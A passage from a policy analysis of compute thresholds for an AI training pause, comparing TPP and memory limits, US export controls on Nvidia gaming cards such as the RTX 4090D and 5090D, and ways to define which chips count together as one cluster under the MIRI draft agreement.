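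The rule made it easier to sell some chips to China. Officials had normally refused such exports, but would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter met other conditions. The Bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By the manufacturers' figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X comes close to both thresholds, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

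The Bureau doesn't explain why it paired the two measures. Officials appear to have drawn the thresholds around the MI325X, and the H20 suggests why one measure would not have been enough. A manufacturer could offer modest arithmetic performance with the fastest memory available if only TPP were limited, or much higher arithmetic performance with slightly slower memory if only bandwidth were. Google's TPU 8t is above both thresholds. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, lists it at 6,528 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 50,400. Five TPU 8ts would fit under the MIRI limit.

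Falling below both thresholds does not make a chip safe. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that H100s fall below both and calls the H200 and MI325X a significant step up from what China can obtain domestically. The thresholds reflect which exports the government was willing to allow, so a drafter has no reason to copy them into a rule about unmonitored clusters.

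The rule's definitions are more useful. Its definition of memory bandwidth covers both high-bandwidth memory and the graphics memory on gaming cards. Any memory traffic not counted there must count as link bandwidth, so a designer can't keep traffic out of the total by moving memory elsewhere. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the declared figures before export, and may test a sample from each batch. A drafter could require the same checks for new chip models instead of relying on manufacturers' data sheets.

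### Cards and desktops on one scale

The table below uses manufacturers' specifications. The gaming cards' speeds come from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Full Specs*, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* and *NVIDIA Ada Lovelace Architecture GPUs List*. The RTX 4070 Ti Super represents the upper middle of the gaming range. The DGX Spark is Nvidia's small desktop AI computer, and the Mac Studio is the 2025 model with Apple's M3 Ultra chip and the largest memory option. Apple doesn't publish a comparable arithmetic speed, so the Mac's score uses an outside estimate of about 28 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

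| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Number needed to pass 253,440 TPP | Number needed to pass 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | 2,820 | 0.18 | 16 | 672 | 90 | 81 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 | 1,008 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 | 1,792 | 38 | 41 |
| DGX Spark | about 2,000 | 0.13 | 128 | 273 | about 127 | 11 |
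| Mac Studio, 512 GB | about 900 | 0.06 | 512 | 819 | about 280 | 3 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 | 4,000 | 108 | 14 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 1 | 80 | 3,350 | 17 | 17 |

The Mac has the lowest TPP in the table, but it can hold a model more than six times as large as an H100 can. The Mac would run the 70-billion-parameter model at up to 12 tokens a second, and the DGX Spark would run it at about four. None of the three gaming cards could hold that model in its own memory at one byte per parameter.

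### What gaming cards lose in training

A gaming card's peak score overstates what it can do in training, partly because the card slows down when it adds numbers more precisely. Training involves adding up thousands of small products. If the chip keeps the running total in 16 bits, it can round away the smallest products, so developers usually have it keep the total in 32 bits. The H100 does this at full speed. *RTX 4090*, a specification page from the GPU-rental company Vast.ai, shows that the gaming card's 16-bit speed falls from 330 to 165 trillion operations per second when it keeps 32-bit totals.

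TPP uses the higher figure. By the lower one, an RTX 4090 is worth about 0.17 H100s and an RTX 5090 about 0.21, half their values in the table. The limit would then allow 95 RTX 4090s or 75 RTX 5090s. MIRI assumes 8-bit training in its calculations. HMC Tech's database shows the RTX 4090 also losing half its speed in 8-bit training, while Vast.ai's table shows no loss.

Memory also limits what a chip can train. With a common training method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes to store its value, the latest correction and a record of earlier ones. An RTX 4090 can therefore train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on its own, and an H100 one of about five billion. Developers can save some memory, but they still have to divide larger models among cards that keep exchanging results. RTX 4090s exchange them through their ordinary connection to the computer at 64 gigabytes per second, counting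 both directions, while H100s in the same server have links that run at 900 gigabytes per second.

The authority errs on the side of caution by ignoring these losses, but legitimate owners of gaming cards then reach the limit with less usable computing power.

A drafter could correct part of the error by scoring only operations that keep 32-bit totals. That would halve the 16-bit scores of these gaming cards and leave the H100's unchanged. But developers may learn to train with less precision. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers and periodically moved partial sums into a more precise format. A discount based on today's training methods could become too generous, so the plain TPP formula is safer, even though it is unfair to gaming cards.

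### A limit on total memory

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes comes from MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which proposes covering any cluster with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". The aim is to make it harder to train a large model secretly across many small sites.

An owner reaches the memory limit before the TPP limit if the hardware has less than 198 TPP per gigabyte of memory (253,440 divided by 1,280). The RTX 4090 has 220, so the new memory test adds nothing for it, and the same is true of the RTX 5090. Slower gaming cards can have less than 198. The RTX 4070 Ti Super has about 176, so its owner would pass the memory limit with 81 cards, compared with 90 for the TPP limit. The difference is small, and few people own that many cards.

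For data-centre chips with a lot of memory, the change is much larger. An owner could keep 13 unmonitored H20s instead of 107. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep only nine instead of 16. A university lab with two eight-chip H200 servers would be below the TPP limit but well above the memory limit, so it would have to give up one server or accept monitoring of both.

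Desktop computers cause a different problem because a few of them can exceed the memory limit yet need decades or centuries to reach the draft's training ban of 10²⁴ FLOP. Three 512-gigabyte Macs, with 1,536 gigabytes between them, would need more than 700 years at half their estimated peak speed. Eleven DGX Sparks would need about 23 years. Laptops may soon count as well. devtake's *AI infrastructure* reports that Nvidia's RTX Spark laptops have 128 gigabytes and can run models of 120 billion parameters offline, so a small design office with eleven of them in one room could require inspection.

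MIRI has not settled the wording that determines whether these machines count. Its proposed definition uses "accelerator memory", which could include memory that a desktop's graphics processor shares with the rest of the computer, but the text introducing the definition uses "high-bandwidth memory", which would leave out the Macs, the Sparks and all gaming cards.

The narrower wording would restrict ordinary owners less, but manufacturers could avoid it by using another type of memory. Nvidia has already made server chips without high-bandwidth memory, such as the L20, which has 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. Under the narrower wording, an owner could keep 132 L20s, with 6,336 gigabytes of memory in total.

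A better definition would count every type of memory but apply the test only to clusters with more than, say, two H100-equivalents of arithmetic. This would exempt the three Macs and eleven Sparks but still cover 14 H20s or 27 L20s, which exceed both figures. The exact minimum would need testing against more hardware and against MIRI's analysis of hidden training networks, since an exemption for small groups could help someone who spreads machines across many sites.

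### Which measure for which purpose

TPP is the best main measure for a threshold meant to slow training, because how long a forbidden run takes depends directly on how much arithmetic the owner's chips can do. It is also easy to add up, and US licence applicants already total the TPP of every chip in a shipment, as the export rules published by CustomsMobile require. Memory capacity is a reasonable second test if the drafter expects secret training at many small sites, provided the definition exempts groups of desktops that can do little arithmetic.

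Performance density suits rules about which chips a company may sell, because officials apply those rules to one chip model at a time. Chip-to-chip bandwidth can help show whether machines are working as one cluster, but it should not exempt a chip from the count.

A rule against running dangerous models would need to limit memory capacity and bandwidth, and might still fail. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one 512-gigabyte Mac with a TPP of about 900. If a freely available model of that size were dangerous to run, a TPP limit that exempted personal computers would not keep it off that Mac. A memory limit low enough to do so would make even a single desktop computer subject to inspection.

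## Deciding how to treat gaming cards

An RTX 4090 has a third of the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, whether its owner uses it to play games or train models. A drafter can count gaming cards like any other chip or treat them differently. US export-control officials have treated them differently since October 2023, long enough to show how a manufacturer and its customers respond.

### The data-centre test

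Officials lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 to cover small server chips. According to CSET, they did not want to cover ordinary gaming cards as well, but some of those cards exceed the threshold. The RTX 4070 Ti Super, for example, scores 2,820. So they added a test of whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

If a chip is designed or marketed for data centres, an exporter needs a full licence to send it to China when its TPP is at least 4,800, or when its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre) is at least 5.92. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres faces no such control below a TPP of 4,800, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above, the exporter must notify the government before shipping the chip to China, and may go ahead if officials do not object.

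A chip counts as a data-centre chip if it is either designed or marketed for data centres. According to CSET, officials and company lawyers look for features that mainly matter in a data centre, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections. They also read press releases and data sheets to see whom the manufacturer is selling to.

A manufacturer can't avoid the controls just by advertising a chip differently. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, said that a chip's technical characteristics could still show that it was designed for data centres. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an RTX 4070 Ti that is two slots wide and has a blower or a passive heatsink, which officials would treat as a data-centre board whatever its name. That kind of cooling lets an operator pack many cards side by side in a server.

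A cooler is also one of the easier parts of a card to replace. The test applies to the card as the exporter ships it, so a buyer can still replace the large fans with a blower afterwards. An export official can accept that risk for a single shipment, but knowing how the cards were originally shipped would be little help to an inspector deciding whether 200 cards in a basement are gaming cards.

### Two cards with the same chip design

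Nvidia builds both the L4, a server card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, on the AD104 chip design. The L4 needs a full licence for export to China because it has a TPP of 1,936 and a density of 6.6, but the RTX 4070 Ti doesn't need a licence.

Nvidia runs the gaming card faster than the L4, and its published specifications give the card a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of about 8.7. Tom's Hardware lists the gaming card's TPP as 1,936, but that is the L4's score. If officials classed the gaming card as a data-centre chip, it would need a full licence too. The controls therefore restrict the slower card but not the faster one.

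This makes some sense for someone fitting out a data centre. The L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory and draws 72 watts, while the RTX 4070 Ti has 12 gigabytes and draws 285 watts. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity and limited space would get far more from L4s. But someone who wants to train a model in secret, and can pay the electricity bill, gets about a third more rated arithmetic from each gaming card than from each L4. A limit on unmonitored computing is aimed at people training in secret, so a drafter should not assume that a card unsuited to data centres is harmless.

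The test is also hard to apply without expert help. CSET classified more than 100 chips but could not find the silicon area for some, and it warns companies not to rely on its table for compliance. One company commenting on the 2022 controls told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) that small firms might unknowingly break complicated rules or refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified some of the calculations.

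A rule about monitored facilities would apply to many more people than an export rule does. An exporter can ask the manufacturer for a data sheet, but a university department may have bought its cards second-hand. If a card's treatment depends on its purpose, the authority should publish a list of models so that owners can look theirs up.

### What the lighter procedure requires

The Bureau declined to publish such a list for its own notification procedure. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explains that approval also depends on the buyer, the number of cards and their intended use. The exporter must submit these details, along with the card's TPP, its density and documents showing whether the manufacturer designed and marketed it for data centres or consumers. Officials then have 25 days to require a full licence application.

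Each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. This works for a company ordering cards for its own office, but not for a shop that wants to import a thousand cards and sell them to customers it has not met yet. The procedure is therefore almost useless for ordinary gamers, even though it looks less demanding than a licence and was meant to ease the controls on their cards.

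The procedure also covers some buyers outside China. CSET originally interpreted the rules as allowing an exporter to send an RTX 4090 to the Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, without involving the government. The Bureau's later guidance requires notification for exports to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located. Exports to other buyers in Vietnam need no notification.

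A drafter can borrow from this the idea that the same card may deserve different treatment depending on how many the buyer wants. A rule based only on the card's model cannot account for quantity.

### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090D

The RTX 4090 was about a year old when the October 2023 rule came out. Its TPP of 5,285 exceeded the threshold of 4,800 by about 10 percent. Nvidia told investors that it could no longer export the card to China without a licence, although CSET describes gaming cards as never needing a regular licence.

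Chinese gamers soon felt the effect. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral (2023), a South African technology site, found sellers on the shopping platform Taobao asking up to 29,000 yuan for the card, more than double its US list price of $1,599. Shops were withdrawing the card, though some still sold complete PCs that contained it.

Nvidia then made a version for China, the RTX 4090D. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) reports that Nvidia left 114 of the chip's processing blocks switched on instead of 128, which lowered the TPP in the same proportion, to 4,707, and kept the memory the same. Reviewers found the new card about 10 percent slower in AI work and 5 percent slower in games.

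The card's score was only 2 percent below the threshold, and Nvidia had not fully locked its speed. Owners could overclock it, or run it faster than its rating, until it performed like an RTX 4090. Officials calculate TPP from the rated speed, so overclocking did not change the card's legal status. A drafter could add a margin for overclocking, but manufacturers would then design cards to fall just below the new limit.

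The RTX 4090D matters much less under a rule that adds up an owner's chips. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep 53 RTX 4090Ds without monitoring, compared with 47 RTX 4090s. Nvidia's small reduction in speed was valuable because it made a large legal difference under the export rule, which looks at each card's score separately.

### The RTX 5090 and its China versions

Nvidia did the same with the RTX 5090, whose TPP of 6,704 exceeds the threshold by 40 percent. According to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, Nvidia launched an RTX 5090D for the Chinese market in early 2025. It had the same 32 gigabytes of memory and the same number of general-purpose cores as the original, but Nvidia cut its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. That speed gives a TPP of 4,750, using the same conversion as for the RTX 5090.

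The RTX 5090D also stayed below 4,800, but its memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes per second exceeded a new limit of about 1,400 that SlashGear describes for the Chinese market. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to cancel orders and stop shipping the card. Leaks then described a second version, the RTX 5090D V2, with 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,340 gigabytes per second. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Financial Times, dates the V2's introduction to August 2025.

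Nvidia meant the V2 for gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers also bought it because they could not get Nvidia's better chips. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese customs officials put the card on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026. The site suggests that Beijing wants its AI companies to use Chinese chips.

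| Card | TPP | Memory (GB) | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,936 | 24 | Full US licence |
| RTX 4070 Ti | about 2,560 | 12 | No US control under the October 2023 test |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | US notification, and a licence if officials ask for one |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 24 | No US control under the October 2023 test |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | US notification, and a licence if officials ask for one |
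| RTX 5090D | about 4,750 | 32 | Below the TPP threshold, but Nvidia reportedly withdrew it in 2025 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | about 4,750 | 24 | Designed to meet US limits, but reportedly banned by China in May 2026 |

The V2's score assumes that the leaks were right and Nvidia changed only the memory.

If officials do require a licence for the RTX 5090, the card would easily meet the January 2026 performance limits for case-by-case review. But the other conditions published in the Federal Register suit a data centre better than a shop. The buyer needs procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries.

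The November 2026 rule probably covers the RTX 5090 as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new restriction on foreign data centres applies to the existing categories of controlled advanced chips. The October 2023 rule already included gaming cards with a TPP of at least 4,800 among those chips. On that reading, 1,790 RTX 5090s in a foreign data centre, all serving Chinese companies, would pass the threshold of 12 million TPP. The China versions score below 4,800, so they seem to fall outside the rule.

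The rules for ordinary shops are less clear in some countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies with American parents. Its summary of the rule does not mention gaming cards. Holland & Knight list two licence exceptions that the rule removed, and the notification procedure is not one of them, so exporters can probably still use it. But a shop importing RTX 5090s into Singapore would need legal advice to be sure.

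### How Nvidia keeps its markets apart

Nvidia would lose some of its most profitable sales if large customers could easily use its much cheaper gaming cards, so it has its own reason to separate gamers from data centres. It has tried to do so with a contract, hardware and, for cryptocurrency miners, software.

The licence for the driver, the software a computer needs to operate the card, forbids most use of Nvidia's gaming cards in data centres. Large cloud companies have good reason to comply, since they depend on Nvidia for their other chips. Smaller operators have been less careful, and rental companies openly offer gaming cards by the hour. Only Nvidia can enforce the licence, and it can change the terms whenever it likes, so a drafter should not treat the licence as a safeguard.

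Hardware differences are harder to undo. Nvidia used to sell a connector that joined two of its top gaming cards directly, but the RTX 4090 does not support it. An owner cannot add the missing circuits, so the cards have to exchange data over the computer's slower ordinary connections. This makes training on many cards less efficient but does not prevent it.

In 2021 Nvidia tried to control how people used its gaming cards after buying them. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any, so Nvidia released cards that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and ran them at about half speed. The company then accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from one model. Miners wrote software that recovered part of the lost speed on other models, and by 2022 they had recovered all of it.

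A similar limiter for AI training would be harder to build. Mining repeats one known calculation, which makes it fairly easy to recognise. Training relies on matrix multiplication, but so do modern games, because Nvidia's cards run small AI models to sharpen images and fill in missing frames, as TechCentral's report notes. A limiter would have to slow a developer's calculations without slowing a player's, and people with much more at stake than miners would try to defeat it.

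A simpler rule would reward manufacturers for selling gaming cards with less AI performance. Nvidia cut the RTX 5090D's rated AI speed by 29 percent, and SlashGear expected the card's successor to match the original in games, so the rule might have little effect on players. But anyone who bought hundreds of these cards would still have a lot of computing power.

### Exempt them, count them, or set a floor

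A drafter can exempt gaming cards as a category, count them in full, or count only those above a floor for TPP per card. The table applies each option to four owners, using the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and the US rule's floor of 4,800 TPP. The studio has 100 workstations, 25 with an RTX 5090 and 75 with an RTX 4070 Ti Super. The table's figures are in H100-equivalents and treat all of an owner's hardware as one group.

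| Owner | Exempt gaming cards | Count them in full | Count cards from 4,800 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer with one RTX 5090 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Game studio with 100 workstations | 0 | 23.9 | 10.6 |
| Buyer of 500 RTX 5090s | 0 | 212 | 212 |
| Buyer of 500 RTX 4090Ds | 0 | 149 | 0 |

None of these options would cause problems for individual gamers, because even four RTX 5090s in one machine total only 1.7 H100-equivalents. The choice matters for organisations that own dozens or hundreds of gaming cards.

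#### Exempting the category

An exemption for gaming cards is the easiest rule for owners to follow and the least intrusive. Gamers do not have to look up a card's score, studios can keep their machines and unreleased games on their own premises, and inspectors do not have to visit either.

The buyer of 500 RTX 5090s would also be exempt. The cards cost about $1 million at list price. If they reached half their rated 8-bit speed, as the MIRI draft assumes for H100s, they could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 55 days. These cards slow down when they add numbers precisely, so a reasonable guess is that a real run would go at half that speed and take about 110 days, plus delays in exchanging results. That is still far less than the two years the limit is meant to impose.

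The rule would also give people a stronger motive to use gaming cards. Most AI developers today prefer data-centre chips and can buy or rent them. Once an owner could no longer hold many of them without inspection, gaming cards would be the obvious substitute. Chinese developers who could not get better chips have already turned to the RTX 5090D V2.

The exemption would matter less under a looser ban on training. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban training at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same 500 cards would need about 151 years to reach. A drafter who adopted either ban could therefore exempt gaming cards at this scale. With a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a complete exemption would defeat the purpose of the hardware limit.

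#### Counting them in full

If gaming cards count in full, the authority needs to know only a card's TPP and doesn't have to decide what the card is for. A manufacturer gains almost nothing by designing a card to fall just below a threshold. The buyer of 500 RTX 5090s passes the limit with the 38th card. The MIRI draft comes close to this option with its clause on repurposed hardware.

This simplicity is a drawback for the studio. Its machines add up to 23.9 H100-equivalents, so it would have to give up some of them or put them under monitoring. An artist can work on a remote machine but may notice a delay between moving the pen and seeing the line. The studio would also keep unfinished games in a place open to outside inspectors. An internet café with 90 RTX 4070 Ti Supers would also exceed the limit, although its customers only play games.

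Full counting also overstates what these organisations could do. The studio's cards sit in 100 separate computers on an office network, which is a poor setup for training a large model. But the owner could move them into a few racks, and the authority would have no way of knowing in advance. With full counting, the authority accepts an overestimate so that it doesn't have to trust the owner's intentions.

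#### Counting cards above a floor

With a floor of 4,800, the studio's 75 cheaper cards no longer count, and the other 25 come to 10.6 H100-equivalents. The studio therefore stays below the limit without having to explain its business. The buyer of 500 RTX 5090s still has to use a monitored facility.

The floor must apply only to gaming cards. If it applied to every chip, an owner could keep any number of L4s, because each scores 1,936, which is below the floor. The drafter therefore needs the data-centre test, or a list of models, to decide which cards the floor exempts. If the rule also limits memory, the exemption must cover memory too, because the studio's 75 cheaper cards have 1,200 gigabytes in total, nearly all of the 1,280 allowed.

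The last row of the table shows the serious weakness of this option. The RTX 4090D is only 11 percent slower than the RTX 4090, but this option would not count it, and 500 of them could complete the banned run in 79 days at the rated speeds used above. Nvidia has already designed cards to fall just below 4,800 in two generations, so a drafter should expect manufacturers to do it again. They could do so without bad intent, because honest customers would also prefer an uncounted card.

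A lower floor would leave less room for this. At 2,500, for example, the RTX 4090D would count in full, but so would the RTX 4070 Ti Super, and the studio's total would return to 23.9. No per-card floor can distinguish the studio from a determined buyer, because both can use the same cards. They differ in how many cards they have and how they arrange them.

#### Limiting the exemption by number

A drafter could keep the floor but exempt only an owner's first 50 gaming cards below it. In the example, 25 of the studio's cheaper cards would then count, and its total would be 15 H100-equivalents, just under the limit. For the buyer of 500 RTX 4090Ds, 450 cards would count, or about 134 H100-equivalents.

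This would weaken the limit somewhat. An owner could combine 50 exempt cards, each just below 4,800, with 16 H100-equivalents of chips that count toward the limit. At rated speed, the collection could complete the banned run in about a year instead of two. It would take longer in practice, partly because the collection mixes different kinds of hardware.

That seems better than a complete exemption or an unlimited floor. It protects small studios, workshops and most cafés, while a large purchase soon begins to count. The figure of 50 is only an example, and a drafter should test it against the equipment real businesses own. A drafter who cannot accept the shorter delay should count every card and raise the limit slightly for owners who have only gaming cards.

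A studio with several hundred workstations would still exceed the limit under this compromise. Whether it should depends more on whether machines on separate desks, or in separate offices, count as one cluster than on the cards themselves.

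## Deciding which chips count together

Without an aggregation rule, the owner of a thousand H100s could keep them in 63 rooms, with no more than 16 in each, and claim to be within the limit in every room. An inspector could also add up all the gaming PCs in a city and count thousands of H100-equivalents, although no single person could use them all. The rule can be based on where the chips are, how they are connected, who owns them or what they are doing.

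### Four definitions

The MIRI draft agreement counts chips together if they are "physically co-located", if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". Scher and colleagues give the example of a covered cluster made up of three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. They wanted a definition that would keep ordinary people from breaking the rules by accident but still make it difficult to train a model across several small groups of chips.

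The US executive order on AI of October 2023 was much narrower. It covered machines that were both "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that machines count together even if the fast connection between them runs through other machines. The cluster also needed a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Anyone who acquired, built or owned such a cluster, not only a cloud provider, had to tell the government its location and computing power.

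Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but the order did not specify a bit length. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's newer B200 chip a TPP of about 36,000. At that score, it takes about 44,000 B200s to reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 11,000 in 4-bit, so an owner with 20,000 could not have been sure whether to report. A threshold set in TPP avoids this problem.

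California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the same networking speed and the same 10²⁰ operations per second. It left out the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so machines in different towns could have counted as one cluster if a fast enough cable joined them. The bill also had a different purpose, as it was meant to make operators of such clusters identify customers who used enough computing to train a very large model and be able to shut down those customers' work.

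The US export rule of 19 November 2026 counts the computing that a data centre, or a group of "linked data centers", provides to companies from certain countries.

| Rule | Which chips count together | Amount | Duty above that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Those in one place, or with connections above 25 Gbit/s in total, or networked to work together | 16 H100-equivalents | Keep them in a monitored facility |
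| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Those in one data centre that also have links above 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second, about 101,000 H100s | Report them to the government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Those with links above 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second, about 101,000 H100s | Identify certain customers and be able to shut down their work |
| November 2026 export rule | Those in one data centre or in linked ones that serve companies from restricted countries | 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | Obtain a licence |

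A cluster had to meet all of the executive order's conditions, but it only has to meet one of the MIRI draft's tests. A broad definition does little harm at a threshold of 101,000 H100s, which nobody reaches by accident, but at a threshold of 16 it covers many ordinary people.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. The US government had allowed such rentals. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the policy to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that renting out computing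 capacity was not an export.

The new rule requires a licence for such arrangements above 12 million TPP when the data centre is outside the United States. It applies to customers that are companies headquartered in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review converts the threshold into 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

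The count includes only the chips that these companies can use. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without a licence, while one with 800 H100s would need a licence to rent them all to such companies. Indirect use also counts. Holland & Knight point out that the rule covers a customer from another country who rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

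An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among buildings. Data centres count as linked if their networks, through either digital or physical links, let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the government would add them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to customers from the restricted countries.

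The wording leaves some questions open. The definition joins its three functions with "and", so a literal reader could conclude that two sites are not linked if a company shares customers between them but never copies data from one to the other. Legal summaries of the threshold also differ. Legal 500 describes computing power provided to "an entity", while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold if the government adds up all restricted customers, but not if it counts each one separately.

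There is little experience to settle these questions. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January. WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau has the legal authority for all of the rule, because the Bureau earlier supported a bill that would have granted such authority, and Congress has not passed it. A drafter who wants to count chips across several sites would do better to write that power into the law itself.

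Counting by customer suits an export rule, whose purpose is to keep computing away from particular companies. It is less useful for the MIRI draft agreement, which would restrict what anyone can train, because it would miss an owner with 5,000 H100s and no customers.

### Five groups under the MIRI wording

The table applies the MIRI definition to five groups of machines, whose sizes are invented but realistic. Each PC at the gaming event has an RTX 4070 Ti Super, and the volunteers' PCs average 0.2 H100-equivalents. Each machine in the first four rows has an ordinary 1 Gbit/s office connection.

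| Group | H100-equivalents | In one place | Over 25 Gbit/s in total | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet café with 60 RTX 5090s | 25 | Yes | Yes | Only in shared games |
| Gaming event with 1,000 visitors' PCs | 178 | Yes | Yes | Only in shared games |
| Render farm with 100 RTX 4090s | 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University department with 120 RTX 4090s in six buildings | 40 | No | Yes | Occasionally |
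| Volunteer project with 20,000 home PCs | 4,000 | No | Probably | Yes |

One "yes" is enough, so the definition covers all five. Only the render farm resembles what Scher and colleagues had in mind.

#### The café and the gaming event

The café exceeds the limit with its 38th card. Its customers need the computers in front of them, so the owner cannot move the cards to a data centre and keep the business as it is. The government could declare the café itself a monitored facility. But the draft tells governments not to keep chips in more places than inspectors can cover, and a large city may have hundreds of cafés.

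If the café's owner secretly trained a model on all 60 cards day and night, at half their rated 8-bit speed, a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 15 months. It would take nearly four years if the machines were free for only eight hours a night. The risk from the café is small but not quite negligible.

At the event, 1,000 strangers bring PCs totaling 178 H100-equivalents to one hall for a weekend. Ninety of those PCs would be enough to pass the limit. The draft also requires governments to give two weeks' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, and to wait for approval. If gaming cards count as AI chips, an official who read this rule literally could apply it to someone carrying a PC to the hall.

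The location test has the same fault wherever neighbours own computers. A block of flats with 90 RTX 4070 Ti Supers is over the limit, because the definition doesn't mention who owns the chips. Its opening words, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", are broader still. Read literally, they could cover any set at all, including unrelated chips in different countries. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they go on to define a networked cluster. Deleting "any set of AI chips or" would remove the problem.

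#### The render farm

A render farm is a group of machines that computes the images of an animated film. The machines are usually in racks in one room and run unattended, often overnight. Each can work on a different frame, so the machines need to exchange much less data than machines that train a model together.

The farm passes all three tests, and it is hard to call that a mistake. Running at half their rated speed, its 100 RTX 4090s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under a year. An inspector could not tell from the equipment whether the owner was rendering a film or training a model.

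#### The university department

The department has 20 workstations in each of six buildings. Each building holds 6.7 H100-equivalents, which is well below the limit, so the location test does not apply if "co-located" means in the same building.

A group of 120 workstations exceeds the 25 Gbit/s link-speed threshold because the draft adds up the connections between machines. At 1 Gbit/s each, they total 120 Gbit/s. Any office with 26 machines on an ordinary network also exceeds the threshold, so this part of the definition hardly distinguishes data centres from offices.

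Scher and colleagues justify the figure by noting that 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres. That is true of a single connection, which they seem to have had in mind, but the combined bandwidth of enough slow connections can reach any figure.

#### The volunteer project

Folding@home lets people donate their computers' spare time to medical research. The project sends each volunteer's PC a separate piece of a simulation of how proteins move, and the PC returns the result over the internet.

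With 20,000 volunteers, such a project would have about 4,000 H100-equivalents. If each home connection can send 20 Mbit/s, together they can send 400 Gbit/s. Whether these connections run "between" the volunteers' machines is debatable, since each machine exchanges data only with the project's servers. But the machines are certainly "networked to perform workloads together", so the draft would require 20,000 home PCs to be in a monitored facility. In practice the project would have to close or move to rented machines, although nobody in it is training a large model.

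### Wording that would release them

The location test should count chips together only if one person or organisation controls them, or if they are in a building that an operator runs to house computers. This would exempt the block of flats and the visitors' PCs at the event. The second condition is needed because the drafter probably wants to cover data centres whose operators rent floor space to dozens of companies, each with its own small server.

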